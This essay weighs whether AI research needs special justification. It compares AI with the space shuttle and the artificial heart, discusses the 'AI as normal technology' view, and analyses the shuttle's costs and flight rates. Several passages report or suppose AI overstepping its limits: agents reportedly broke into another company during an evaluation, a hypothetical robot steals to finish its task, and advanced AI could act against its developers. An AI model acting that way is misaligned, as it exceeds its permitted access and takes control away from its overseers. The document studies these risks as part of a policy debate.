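# Does Developing Artificial Intelligence Need Special Justification?

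## What it means to ask a technology to justify itself

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things that people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, planning a route or recognising a face. Like other large technical efforts, it costs a great deal and can do harm. The people who propose it therefore owe reasons to those who pay for it, and perhaps also to those who will live with the results. Disputes over AI are often about how good those reasons have to be.

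Some hold that developing AI needs only the ordinary justification expected of any large research or engineering project: a useful goal, a feasible plan, a fair cost and acceptable risk. Others hold that it also needs a special justification because of the kind of technology it is. One argument for the ordinary standard compares AI with two ambitious machines, the space shuttle and the artificial heart. On this argument, if the builders of those machines owed the public only ordinary reasons, AI researchers owe no more than that.

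NASA flew the space shuttle, a reusable crewed spacecraft, from 1981 to 2011. The blog post *space shuttle mistake* (2011) quotes an assessment that ranks it as the most complex machine ever built. A total artificial heart is a mechanical pump that replaces a patient's own heart, and surgeons today use it mostly to keep patients alive until a transplant. Harding's *In Search of the Impossible Machine, the Artificial Heart* recounts how the surgeon Michael DeBakey persuaded President Lyndon Johnson to fund a programme in 1964 that aimed to produce a working heart before the first moon landing.

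Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 these are large models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which can converse, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as good as people at nearly every task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, in a version describing the field as of early 2026, leaves open whether AI is on course to reach AGI.

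### Where the comparison comes from

It is unclear who first compared AI to the shuttle and the artificial heart, so the comparison has to be judged on its merits. The artificial heart and the space programme, at least, are natural to compare. Harding describes two American races of the 1960s, one to reach the moon and one to build a working artificial heart. Both apparently ended in 1969, when surgeons at the Texas Heart Institute implanted the first total artificial heart three months before Apollo 11 took off. The shuttle was one of the later projects that the moon landings led to.

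Writers have compared AI to earlier technologies. In *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, William Chace (1984), an English professor at Stanford, told an audience of alumni that people had once regarded the automobile, the radio and the airplane with awe and even terror, and had then mastered them. He predicted the same for the computer. He allowed that nuclear energy might be beyond human control, but he did not put AI in that category. The other popular comparison is the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina report calls for a similar crash programme from Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, and Ron Brachman, who had directed AI work at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Martin and Halina think the comparison mostly fails.

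Whether AI seems to need special justification depends partly on which technology it is compared to. Few people think anyone should have held a public inquiry before building the first radio, or that an ordinary budget review was enough for the atomic bomb. The space shuttle and the artificial heart fall somewhere in between. Both were expensive and technically daring, received public money, and mainly endangered a small number of people who had agreed to the risk.

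### The four questions of an ordinary review

Reviewers of a large project in a ministry, foundation or company want to know whether the goal is worth having, whether it can be reached, whether the project is a good use of the money, and whether the risk is acceptable to those who bear it.

The worth of most engineering goals is easy to state. *Developing a Grounded View of AI* (2025) says that engineering exists to serve human needs, and a patient with a failing heart has an obvious one. Research with no user in sight is harder to defend. AIhub's *the usefulness of useless ai* (2020) asks why taxpayers should pay for AI theory that leads to no recognisable product, and concedes that the usual replies, that the work is interesting or that space exploration gave the world Teflon, are poor. It argues instead that much useful knowledge does not come from attacking a chosen problem directly,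 because somebody first has to find out what the problem is. That is a reasonable case for a modest grant, but it weakens as the sum grows, since the money for one spacecraft could fund a lot of curiosity-driven research.

Feasibility has a strict meaning in mature engineering. Engineers design an artefact to a specification, check that it conforms, and can then predict its behaviour from rules fixed beforehand. *Developing a Grounded View of AI* adds that generations of engineers have passed down practices for removing the interactions between parts that make a system fail. Research cannot meet this standard, and funders do not expect it to. In 1955 John McCarthy and Claude Shannon sought money from the Rockefeller Foundation for the summer study at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. A history from the National Academies Press records that two of the foundation's officers, Warren Weaver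 and Robert Morison, were sceptical at first. Morison pressed the applicants to involve a wider range of people, and they returned in September with a broader proposal and two more leaders, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester.

The proposal rested on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Neither officer could check this, but they could judge whether these people were likely to learn something in one summer. A research plan is therefore feasible if its next step makes sense, even if nobody knows whether the final goal is achievable.

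Judging a project's cost always means comparing it with the alternatives. A project with a good goal and a sound plan can still be the wrong purchase if another route to the same goal is cheaper. The shuttle assessment makes this kind of criticism, arguing that simpler designs were available in 1971 and that one of them would probably have been the better choice.

The question about risk has two readings, and much of the argument over AI depends on which one a reviewer has in mind. A risk may be acceptable because a reviewer judges, on other people's behalf, that it is small enough, or because those people have agreed to it. Heart surgery meets both conditions, since the surgeon judges the operation reasonable and the patient consents. Third-party risk can meet only the first, because it falls on people who neither take part in a project nor agreed to it. People who live beside a chemical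 plant, for example, have usually not formally agreed to its risks. Society ordinarily handles such risks through safety standards and liability law, and rarely asks each person for consent.

Many defences of technology skip all four questions by appealing to inevitability. In a project for Swarthmore College's *Intro to AI*, students observe that it sounds a bit ridiculous to ask whether a line of research should be done at all, because people assume innovation is good, or at least unstoppable. They note that people have often used this idea as a justification, arguing that America had to build the atomic bomb because Germany otherwise would, and that well-meaning scientists must pursue cloning because others will pursue it with worse intentions. If others would go ahead anyway, that is a reason to think one country's restraint would achieve little, but it does not show that the goal is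 worthwhile or the risk acceptable.

### Two demands under one name

People who want a special justification for AI may want either of two different things. The benefit demand is that AI should get funding only if it promises more than a normal project would, because it is so costly, strange or ambitious. The safeguard demand is that work should continue only with stronger proof of safety or the consent of more people.

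The demand that a technology be justified by its benefits is common in popular writing about AGI. World of Weird Things' *why do we want to build a fully fledged a.g.i* (2012) considers possible gains, including a companion, an understanding of the human mind and an answer to how intellect arises, and finds each of them doubtful. Futurism's *Why Should We Bother Building Human-Level AI* put the question to five experts, whose answers included machines that manage the world better than people do. Answers on that scale are superlative claims, which say that a technology will transform or save humanity and which its backers then use as the reason to build it. The adjective comes from the rhetorician Dale Carrico, whom Soft Machines' *The uses and abuses of speculative futurism* credits with the phrase "superlative technology discourse". In Amor Mundi's *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy*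 (2007), Carrico treats superintelligence as a worldly version of divine omniscience.

There are two reasons to be wary of the benefit demand. First, it is not unique to AI. The New Atlantis' *Getting Space Exploration Right* raises the same sort of question about space flight when it asks why human beings should explore space at all. Second, the demand rewards the wrong people. If a funder will pay only for projects that promise to transform the world, an applicant who makes that promise has an advantage over one who promises a better tool for reading X-rays, and a modest proposal may lose to a reckless one.

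The safeguard demand comes from a worry about harm, which would remain even if every promised benefit arrived. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) concludes that developers of AGI should have to show that the risks are manageable, rather than opponents having to show that they are not. It also calls for a justification beyond "we can, therefore we should", on the ground that the long-term value of general intelligence is itself uncertain. That second point is closer to the benefit demand, and the two demands are easy to confuse.

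Proof of safety also differs from consent, because experts can assess evidence in private but only the people affected can give permission. An essay in the magazine Noema, which Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power* summarises, is about permission. The writer wants to know who gets to decide what kinds of intelligence people build, and does not want AI companies to make that decision. A flawless safety test would not resolve that complaint.

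A person can accept either of the two demands and reject the other. Suppose an electricity company wants to develop an AI system that balances supply and demand on the grid and expects it to cut fuel use by one per cent. An official reviewing the plan might reject the benefit demand, because she thinks one per cent is a good enough return to approve the money and does not need the system to end climate change. But a fault could black out a million homes, and engineers cannot predict the behaviour of a system that learns from data as well as they can predict conventional control software. She therefore accepts the safeguard demand and insists on a public hearing in the region and a longer trial than she would ask of conventional software, with human operators able to take over. Another reviewer might accept only the benefit demand for a chess program, asking what the public would gain from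 it while seeing nothing in it to fear.

Something close to the official's position was published forty years ago. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at SRI International, had argued in AI Magazine that AI would put many people out of work and that this need not be bad. The magazine ran letters in response under the title *AI's Impact on Employment*, including one from David Drager of the University of Pennsylvania. Drager complained of "the sheer power of fantasy" that AI researchers show when seeking funding or otherwise justifying their work, and he asked how often a factory had held a vote on whether to automate. He saw the grand promises as a flaw in the case for AI, and he still wanted workers to have a say.

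Nilsson denied that his forecast had anything to do with funding. On the vote, he replied that a ballot offering workers only automation without an income, or their dull job with one, would be a "rigged election". They might well choose automation, he said, if it came with an income that did not depend on work. Neither man seems to have objected to asking the workers, but they disagreed about which choices would really be on offer. Any scheme of consent for AI has to deal with that question too.

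### What is under judgement, and who judges

The question "Has AI been justified?" is too vague to answer until one knows what "AI" refers to. The term may mean a whole field of research, one grant, the training of one system, or a product on sale, and different people have the power to say no to each.

| What people judge | The decision | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| A field of research | Whether to support, steer or restrict this kind of work at all | Legislators, and voters through them; national funding bodies |
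| A grant or programme | Whether this team should have this money for this plan | A public agency or foundation; an ethics board if the work involves human subjects |
| The training of one system | Whether to build this model, at this scale and with these precautions | The developer's managers and board; investors, who can refuse capital |
| A product | Whether to release it for a stated use | The developer; a regulator, where the law gives it the power; then the buyers |

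Each judge considers only part of the matter. An investor cares about returns and has little reason to count harm to strangers unless the company will have to pay for it. An ethics board typically protects the volunteers in a study and has no mandate to consider how the findings will affect society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, large AI companies typically had their own ethics or safety committees, but most of these disappeared in the 2020s. Voters can consider the widest range of effects, but voting is the least precise way to judge a technology, since an election is seldom about just one.

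Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga (2021), in *Research in AI has Implications for Society*, ask whether society may restrict AI research because of what others might later do with it, even when the researchers behave properly. They mostly defend free research, which they consider compatible with fairly tight political control over the development and use of technology. They want scientists to produce knowledge, ethicists to weigh its implications, and politicians to have the final say on how and when society pursues and deploys it. They fear that merging these roles would politicise science or make ethics serve company interests.

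Timing complicates any such scheme. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga cite David Collingridge's 1980 dilemma: people can shape a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. Judging a whole field early relies on guesswork, while judging a product allows better evidence but happens after the developer has spent the money and other firms may have copied the method. Training a frontier system falls awkwardly between research and use, because the model a company trains to learn what is possible may be the one it sells a few months later.

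A verdict on one of these things does not carry over to the others. A worthwhile field can contain a foolish grant, and a safe, useful product does not show that its maker's next, much larger system will be safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suggestion that minor quibbles about AI do not matter beside the enormous benefits of AGI. Anyone who argues this is using a hope about the whole field to excuse the faults of a particular product. Opponents make the reverse mistake if they take one biased face-recognition system as proof that nobody should study machine vision.

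## The argument that AI research needs only ordinary justification

The argument for the ordinary standard concerns AI research, meaning the field and the programmes within it, rather than every AI product on sale. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People rightly ask only ordinary justification of ambitious engineering projects such as the space shuttle and the artificial heart.
2. AI research is ambitious engineering.
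3. AI research does not differ from those projects in any way that calls for a different standard.
4. Therefore AI research needs only ordinary justification.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, but that does not mean AI research will meet the ordinary standard. A funder who accepts the argument can still refuse to fund the research, as British funders often did after the Lighthill report of 1973 concluded that AI had fallen far short of what was promised. The standard is also strict enough to rule out implanting a mechanical heart without asking the patient.

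Critics reject different premises. David Drager asked how often a factory had held a vote on automation. His question counts against the premise that ordinary review is enough for engineering in general, because if workers deserve a say whenever a machine may replace them, ordinary review was too narrow long before AI. Others doubt that AI research is engineering, at least when its goal is AGI, because engineers work to a specification and nobody has agreed on one for AGI. Most critics deny that AI is similar enough to other projects. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* demands that AGI developers prove the risks manageable, which makes sense only if AI differs from other engineering in some way that matters.

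The claim that there is no relevant difference is hard to prove, because a supporter can only answer the proposed differences one at a time. Some are easy to dismiss. Frontier AI is very expensive, but so was the shuttle, and ordinary review already considers cost. Irreversible harm to people outside the project would be harder to dismiss, because the shuttle and the heart mainly endangered volunteers.

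### Why grand promises may do harm

Some writers think a grand case for AI is harmful as well as unnecessary. Carrico (2007), in *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, extends his comparison between superintelligence and divine omniscience by matching extreme longevity to omnipotence and limitless abundance to perfect goodness. He argues that these hopes get whatever sense they have from ordinary things that people already produce together, respectively tested knowledge, healthcare that patients consent to, and shared wealth. He objects that the grand versions draw attention away from present needs and take the ordinary ones out of politics. It is hard to know, for example, how voters would debate a promise that nobody will die in the way they can debate a hospital budget.

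In a later essay, *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) argues that there is no such thing as technology in general, only particular devices and techniques that help some people and not others. Anyone who calls one an improvement should therefore say whom it helps and what its drawbacks are. He thinks futurists avoid the question by treating AI as inevitable, usually by citing Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He notes that nuclear power too cheap to meter and the paperless office were once considered inevitable too.

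Some of this has aged badly. Carrico thought Moore's Law would no sooner produce a superintelligent machine than a growing pile of abacuses would, but extra computing power contributed a great deal to the AI systems of 2026. A claim's resemblance to religion also doesn't show that it is false. The claim that AI will cure most diseases is about medicine, and a reviewer still has to check it. But Carrico's complaint about appeals to inevitability still holds.

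Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that lead AI researchers to choose bad goals, and argue that pursuing AGI makes all six worse. Several of the traps come from vagueness. Researchers who use the same word may wrongly believe they share a goal, and almost any result can count as progress towards a target that nobody has defined. Calling a system "general" also lets its developers put off deciding what it is for, so testers have no standard operating conditions to test it under.

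The remaining traps concern who chooses the goals, and why. Researchers may treat the definition of intelligence as a technical matter, although it involves judging which abilities are worth having. Money and fashion can lead them to pursue goals with little merit, such as the top score on a popular benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems). The people a general system would affect seldom help to set its goals, and neither do experts in the fields where it would be used.

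They propose having many specific goals and involving more people in choosing them. That comes close to the ordinary standard, since a reviewer cannot judge the usefulness or feasibility of something the applicant cannot define. They admit they cannot rule out the alternative of defining AGI better, perhaps with graded levels like those for self-driving cars. But they think people are attracted to AGI because it offers the field a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals.

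The paper's weakest part is its proposed replacement for AGI as a goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field must have a unifying goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and an AGI company could adopt it without changing anything. A defender of AGI could add that several of the companies whose founders set out to build it now make the most capable systems in the world. The goal of building AGI evidently attracts talent and money, but that does not show that pursuing AGI was the best use of either.

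### AI as normal technology

Even if grand promises do harm, AI might still be a special case. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument that it is not in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal technology" to describe AI today, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply a minor effect. They oppose the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

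Their comparison with electricity differs from the one with the shuttle and the heart. Somebody had to approve the budgets for those projects, but nobody ever approved or rejected electricity as a whole. Governments regulated its uses, with wiring codes for buildings and rules for power companies. Treating AI like the shuttle therefore means judging programmes before they start, while treating it like electricity mostly means judging what people do with it. Both count as ordinary treatment, so a supporter of the ordinary standard should say which one she means.

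Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what AI can do from what people do with it. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations then take years to change how they work. Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage: large language models, an AI code editor, individuals who make simple apps with AI, and finally "extreme personalization". Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in the laboratory need not cause a sudden change in society.

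People who argue that AI research needs only ordinary justification take much of their evidence from history. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. AI has met similar obstacles. The company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data had included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which indicated that the doctor already suspected sepsis.

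Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey, which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The survey was done early in the spread of these tools, so it is better evidence that adoption started slowly than that it will stay slow.

They therefore conclude that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its deployment rather than its development. If they are right, ordinary review is probably enough for research, and regulators should concentrate on use. This view became harder to maintain in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that no customer had deployed broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, during an evaluation. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) respond to this and similar cases, and present their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity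 and AI safety communities.

Narayanan and Kapoor's safety argument relies on how organisations hand over responsibility. Before anyone trusts a system with important decisions, it has to perform reliably on lesser ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that advanced AI might act against its developers' intentions on a catastrophic scale, but they call this a speculative risk, because its true probability may be zero and further research could settle whether it is.

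They also refuse to weigh such risks by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Car insurers can estimate probabilities from records of past accidents, and poker players can calculate them from the rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no such records or rules, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

### Resilience instead of restriction

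Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to build resilience, the ability to withstand harm, rather than try to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a thief, so a refusal rule will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work against fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.

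They reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting powerful AI to a few organisations through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread, and that if everyone depends on a few guarded models, one leak or flaw can do enormous damage.

Many of the policies they support would help whatever AI turns out to be. They want governments to fund research on AI risks, require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, set up early warning systems, collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers. They would also strengthen the free press and the labour market, and consider taxing AI companies to pay for journalism and the arts. Other measures, such as open models and several competing regulators, suit a world in which AI is normal but might make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They recommend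 these cautiously and want policymakers to be ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor want ordinary treatment for AI research, but they also want the rest of society to make an unusual effort to prepare for its results. An ordinary review would not ask for that much. Permission to develop the artificial heart, for example, did not depend on a healthier press.

### How Narayanan and Kapoor answer their critics

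*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word for a view that seems to expect something like AGI within a few decades. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, admires the label but expects people to misinterpret it. The reviewer adds that the argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

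Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they mean only that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, whose effects on society have often been surprising. They are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They add that a disappointing new model is not evidence for their view, because they expect AI to affect society slowly even if it keeps improving quickly.

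A more serious objection is that gradual effects do not make a technology normal. *AI is not normal technology* calls that inference a non sequitur, since effects may be gradual only at first. It says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs over the next decade, but asks whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to have ruled this out. They assume that familiar patterns will hold unless there is specific evidence against them.

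*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) suggests what such evidence might look like. AI would stop following the normal path if simple trends no longer predicted its performance, or if audits and incident reports no longer reduced harm. Most current uses, such as customer service and coding assistants, are still on that path.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 forecast of imminent superintelligence, asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that better design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as regulation. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement, but they acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and more likely so if anyone achieved it.

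By September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was saying that the loop had started inside his company, according to the Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now*. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say this development is the most likely to prove them wrong.

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs, but he thinks AI's dangers are abnormal because even its developers do not know which abilities will emerge. He therefore rejects the premise that AI is like other engineering, and he supports extraordinary government restrictions on what companies may sell. In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers need not wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. On misuse,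 they argue that defenders can use AI too. Programmers have had superhuman tools for finding software flaws for years, and these became important to defence.

They then ask the government to justify its restrictions. In their view, a restriction is more extraordinary if it responds to predicted rather than demonstrated harm, falls on companies that do not directly cause the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be. Their example is encryption software, which the US government once restricted because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later reversed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

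That is a good argument against hasty bans, but it does not show that any AI project deserves support. An official could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about restrictions and still reject an AI grant application because the project has no useful goal.

### Supporters who promise more

Some supporters of AI research do rest their case on an exceptional benefit. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher, has argued that good AI is civilisation's best chance of survival. He thinks civilisation changes too quickly to be stable, and that war, plague or an accident has a fair chance of destroying it within the next ten thousand years. A settlement around another star would be a safeguard, because signals take years to travel between stars, making it hard for the two groups to bring about the same disaster at once. A ship that could keep generations of people alive would be enormous, but a machine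 intelligence could be small and use little power. It could mine an asteroid, build copies of itself and eventually prepare places for people to live.

Langford at least sets out the steps of his argument, so readers can question each one. But his timescale weakens the case for hurrying. If the danger is spread evenly over ten thousand years, delaying AI by fifty years to make it safer would expose civilisation to only 0.5 per cent of that danger. A badly designed AI might also be one of the disasters he fears.

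Langford can accept every premise of the ordinary argument, but his defence of AI research is stronger than that argument requires. This creates a problem that a team promising better machine translation does not have. Anyone who counts the survival of civilisation as a benefit of AI must also consider the objection that AI risks destroying it.

### Promising transformation and asking for ordinary scrutiny

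AI companies also make extreme claims about their work, which critics can use to argue against the ordinary standard. In 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that AI could contribute more than anyone to progress in nearly every field, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Critics can object that it is inconsistent for a developer to raise money on promises like this and then ask regulators to treat its work as ordinary engineering. The work may need more than ordinary review if the promise is true, while a false promise gives investors grounds for complaint and should not count as a benefit in the review.

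The objection is weaker than it seems, because a normal technology can also transform society. Electricity did, and a company can promise benefits on that scale and ask for the treatment electricity received without contradicting itself. That changes if the company also expects a machine that people may be unable to control. Wang warned of such a machine, and anyone who agrees with him must reject the premise that AI is no different from other engineering.

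Wang, however, asked for more than ordinary scrutiny, saying that the industry probably needed to depart from its "default path". Amodei wants to require every AI company to have outside evaluators working inside it, and the Hindustan Times reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed with his call to slow down. These executives' statements are at least consistent. The objection applies better to a company that advertises superintelligence to investors and then opposes any special rules.

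Governments should not let companies that warn about AI decide what special scrutiny will apply. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, a column in The Indian Express, argues that the companies' warnings should inform policy without determining it, because the companies have a commercial interest in the rules. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders who say that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, a column in ITWeb, adds that warnings about the distant future should not excuse executives from showing what their present spending achieves. This is an ordinary justification, which a company can owe in addition to any special one.

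Supporters of the ordinary standard can fairly reply that the boldest firms' claims do not commit the rest of the field. A university group that trains software to recognise diseased crops has not promised to build superintelligence. Holding it to Wang's forecast would be as unfair as holding a cancer researcher to the claims of a clinic that sells miracle cures.

The reply is weaker when applied to the direction of the whole field. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that even leading universities have only a fraction of the computing power of large companies, which gives industry an advantage in setting the field's goals. A government deciding whether to support AI research in general therefore cannot treat the boldest firms as a fringe. For a single grant, the reviewer should look at what the applicants have claimed. If the crop-disease group writes that its software is a step towards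 AGI, and that AGI will end hunger, the reviewer can fairly ask for evidence of both claims.

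## How the space shuttle and the artificial heart were judged

The argument for the ordinary standard rests partly on the claim that people asked only for ordinary justification of the space shuttle and the artificial heart. According to surviving records, reviewers of both projects asked about the goal, the plan, the cost and the risk, but they asked some of these questions much more carefully than others.

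### What the shuttle was for

In 1970 President Richard Nixon said that space spending had to take its place within "a rigorous system of national priorities". The National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision* recounts that he asked for cheaper space operations but stopped well short of endorsing a shuttle. He endorsed one in January 1972. NASA's 1972 account, *Space Shuttle*, estimated that development would cost about $5.5 billion over six years and said the shuttle would replace most of the country's single-use rockets.

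NASA had hired the consulting firm Mathematica to study the shuttle's economics. In the resulting report, *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*, Heiss and Morgenstern (1972) held that only an investment's goals can justify it, whether those goals are political, military, scientific or commercial. In their view, the government should therefore build a shuttle only if it could show conclusively what the shuttle would carry, and that those uses mattered to the people paying for it.

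But their own study did not judge any of those goals. Heiss and Morgenstern took a list of missions that NASA and the Defense Department expected to fly between 1979 and 1990 and looked for the cheapest way to fly them. They concluded that a shuttle was a good way to do this if the country wanted all these missions.

Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, noticed the gap a year later. The office's *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973) responded to questions from Senator Walter Mondale. The auditors said they had not judged the worth of the missions either, and pointed out that Congress had not yet considered whether the planned satellites deserved funding. Two long reviews of the shuttle had now left open the most basic of the ordinary questions, whether its missions were worth doing.

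### Why everything depended on the flight rate

Heiss and Morgenstern compared the cost of flying the same missions with expendable rockets and with a shuttle. The saving from using the shuttle was the most the country could sensibly spend on developing it and buying the first fleet. They discounted future savings by 10 per cent a year, because a dollar saved later is worth less than a dollar spent now. At that rate, the auditors explained, a dollar needed in 1990 was worth 16 cents in 1971.

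The country could afford to spend $10.2 billion with 514 flights over the twelve years, or $13.9 billion with 624 flights, which included more military missions. Heiss and Morgenstern expected the actual cost to be about $7.5 billion, including five shuttles, a second launch site and a "space tug" to move satellites into higher orbits. The project would break even at 25 to 30 flights a year.

Most of the expected savings came not from cheap launches but from the satellites, which a shuttle could bring home for repair and reuse at 30 to 40 per cent of their original cost. These savings would justify a launch cost of up to about $10 million. They also made the study more sensitive to the number of flights, because the shuttle had to fly often enough to fetch satellites as well as deliver them.

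The forecast was plausible at the time. Heiss and Morgenstern calculated that American launches in the late 1960s had been equivalent to 61 shuttle flights a year, and Soviet launches to 65, so a break-even point of 30 flights a year looked cautious. They also claimed, probably with some reason, that hardly any single investment had ever been studied so thoroughly. NASA, its contractors and others had looked at hundreds of possible designs, and Heiss and Morgenstern compared a much shorter list in detail. A fully reusable shuttle would have cost $12.8 billion to develop and buy, but only $4.6 million a flight. The version they recommended was much cheaper to develop but needed a new fuel tank for every flight. NASA could afford it in the 1970s partly because it pushed costs into the 1980s.

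In March 1972 NASA planned 581 shuttle flights and claimed that the shuttle would save $5.2 billion compared with existing rockets. In April 1973, while the General Accounting Office (GAO) was checking that claim, NASA gave it a new plan with 779 flights and savings of $16 billion. About a third of the new flights would carry experiments that stayed aboard the shuttle, work that expendable rockets could not do without a separate space station. GAO did not have time to examine the new figures properly, but it noted that nearly all of the extra savings came from estimates of satellite costs.

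The auditors did have time to discount NASA's 1972 figures. If the comparison ended in 1990, the shuttle would cost $14.4 billion, existing rockets $14.2 billion and a new family of expendable rockets $13.4 billion. If it ran to 2020, the shuttle would cost the least, but only $0.4 billion less than the new rockets. That result depended on accepting all of NASA's assumptions, including a useful life of forty years and costs that never rose.

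NASA had also told the public that the shuttle would put a pound of cargo into orbit for $160. The auditors calculated that it would cost $3,500, compared with $3,100 on existing rockets. NASA's arithmetic was correct, but it had left out the cost of development and assumed that every flight would be full, although the planned cargoes averaged about 12 per cent of capacity.

### A worked example

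The more often a shuttle flies in a year, the less each flight costs. Suppose a programme must spend $450 million every year on staff, launch sites and maintenance, even if nothing flies, and each flight adds $10 million for fuel and parts. The cost per flight is then $450 million divided by the number of flights that year, plus $10 million.

| Flights in the year | Share of fixed cost per flight | Extra cost of each flight | Total per flight |
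|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $9 million | $10 million | $19 million |
| 30 | $15 million | $10 million | $25 million |
| 4.5 | $100 million | $10 million | $110 million |

The cost figures are invented, but the flight rates are real. A NASA account reproduced in American Spacecraft's *More, Better, Cheaper* projected more than fifty flights a year, and thirty was the more demanding of Heiss and Morgenstern's break-even points. The shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, or about four and a half times a year. Falling from fifty flights to thirty adds only $6 million to the cost of each flight, which a programme might survive, but falling from thirty to four and a half adds another $85 million. A forecast therefore does little damage to the case for a programme if it is slightly too high, but ruins that case if it is several times too high.

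The same applies to NASA's one-time costs. The $8.1 billion it expected to pay for development and procurement comes to about $14 million a flight over 581 flights, but $60 million over 135. At the lower of Heiss and Morgenstern's forecasts, the shuttle would have flown 135 times in a little over three years.

The promised $10 million per launch left out development, so the auditors' table is a fairer basis for comparing promised and actual costs. It put the total cost of the shuttle as a launch system at $16.1 billion for 581 flights, or about $28 million each in 1971 dollars (very roughly $150 million in 2010 prices). An essay in the journal Inference, which is hostile to sending people into space, puts the actual cost of the programme at about $199 billion by 2010, or nearly $1.5 billion a flight. The two totals may not cover exactly the same things, but no plausible adjustment would close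 a tenfold gap.

NASA based its planned customer prices on the same forecast. It intended to charge between one third and two thirds of the price of a launch on an expendable rocket, and to recover the cost of the fleet and its ground facilities over twelve years, but not the cost of research and development. With so few flights, those prices could not have recovered the cost of the fleet and facilities.

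### When the savings looked doubtful

In April 1973 NASA told the auditors that the justification for the shuttle "in the first instance is not economics". NASA had already said something similar the year before, and the auditors reported that it had calculated savings partly because the Office of Management and Budget wanted it to. NASA's other reasons for the shuttle were that it could retrieve satellites, make human work in space routine and let the country take advantage of opportunities nobody had yet foreseen.

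GAO agreed that Congress should decide on other grounds. It suggested that Congress consider how space ranked among national interests, the value of any new technology, the shuttle's unique abilities, national prestige, and whether the country should commit to flying people when a fatal accident could turn the public against the space programme. It did not say how much weight each should have.

The list is sensible, but none of its items is quantified, so a project that fails on cost can easily be justified by prestige instead. An applicant can have several good reasons, but each needs its own evidence, and the case for unforeseen opportunities is hard to test. *Inference* argues that the best justification for the shuttle turned out to be its 36 flights to build and supply the International Space Station, which the essay considers another project of limited value.

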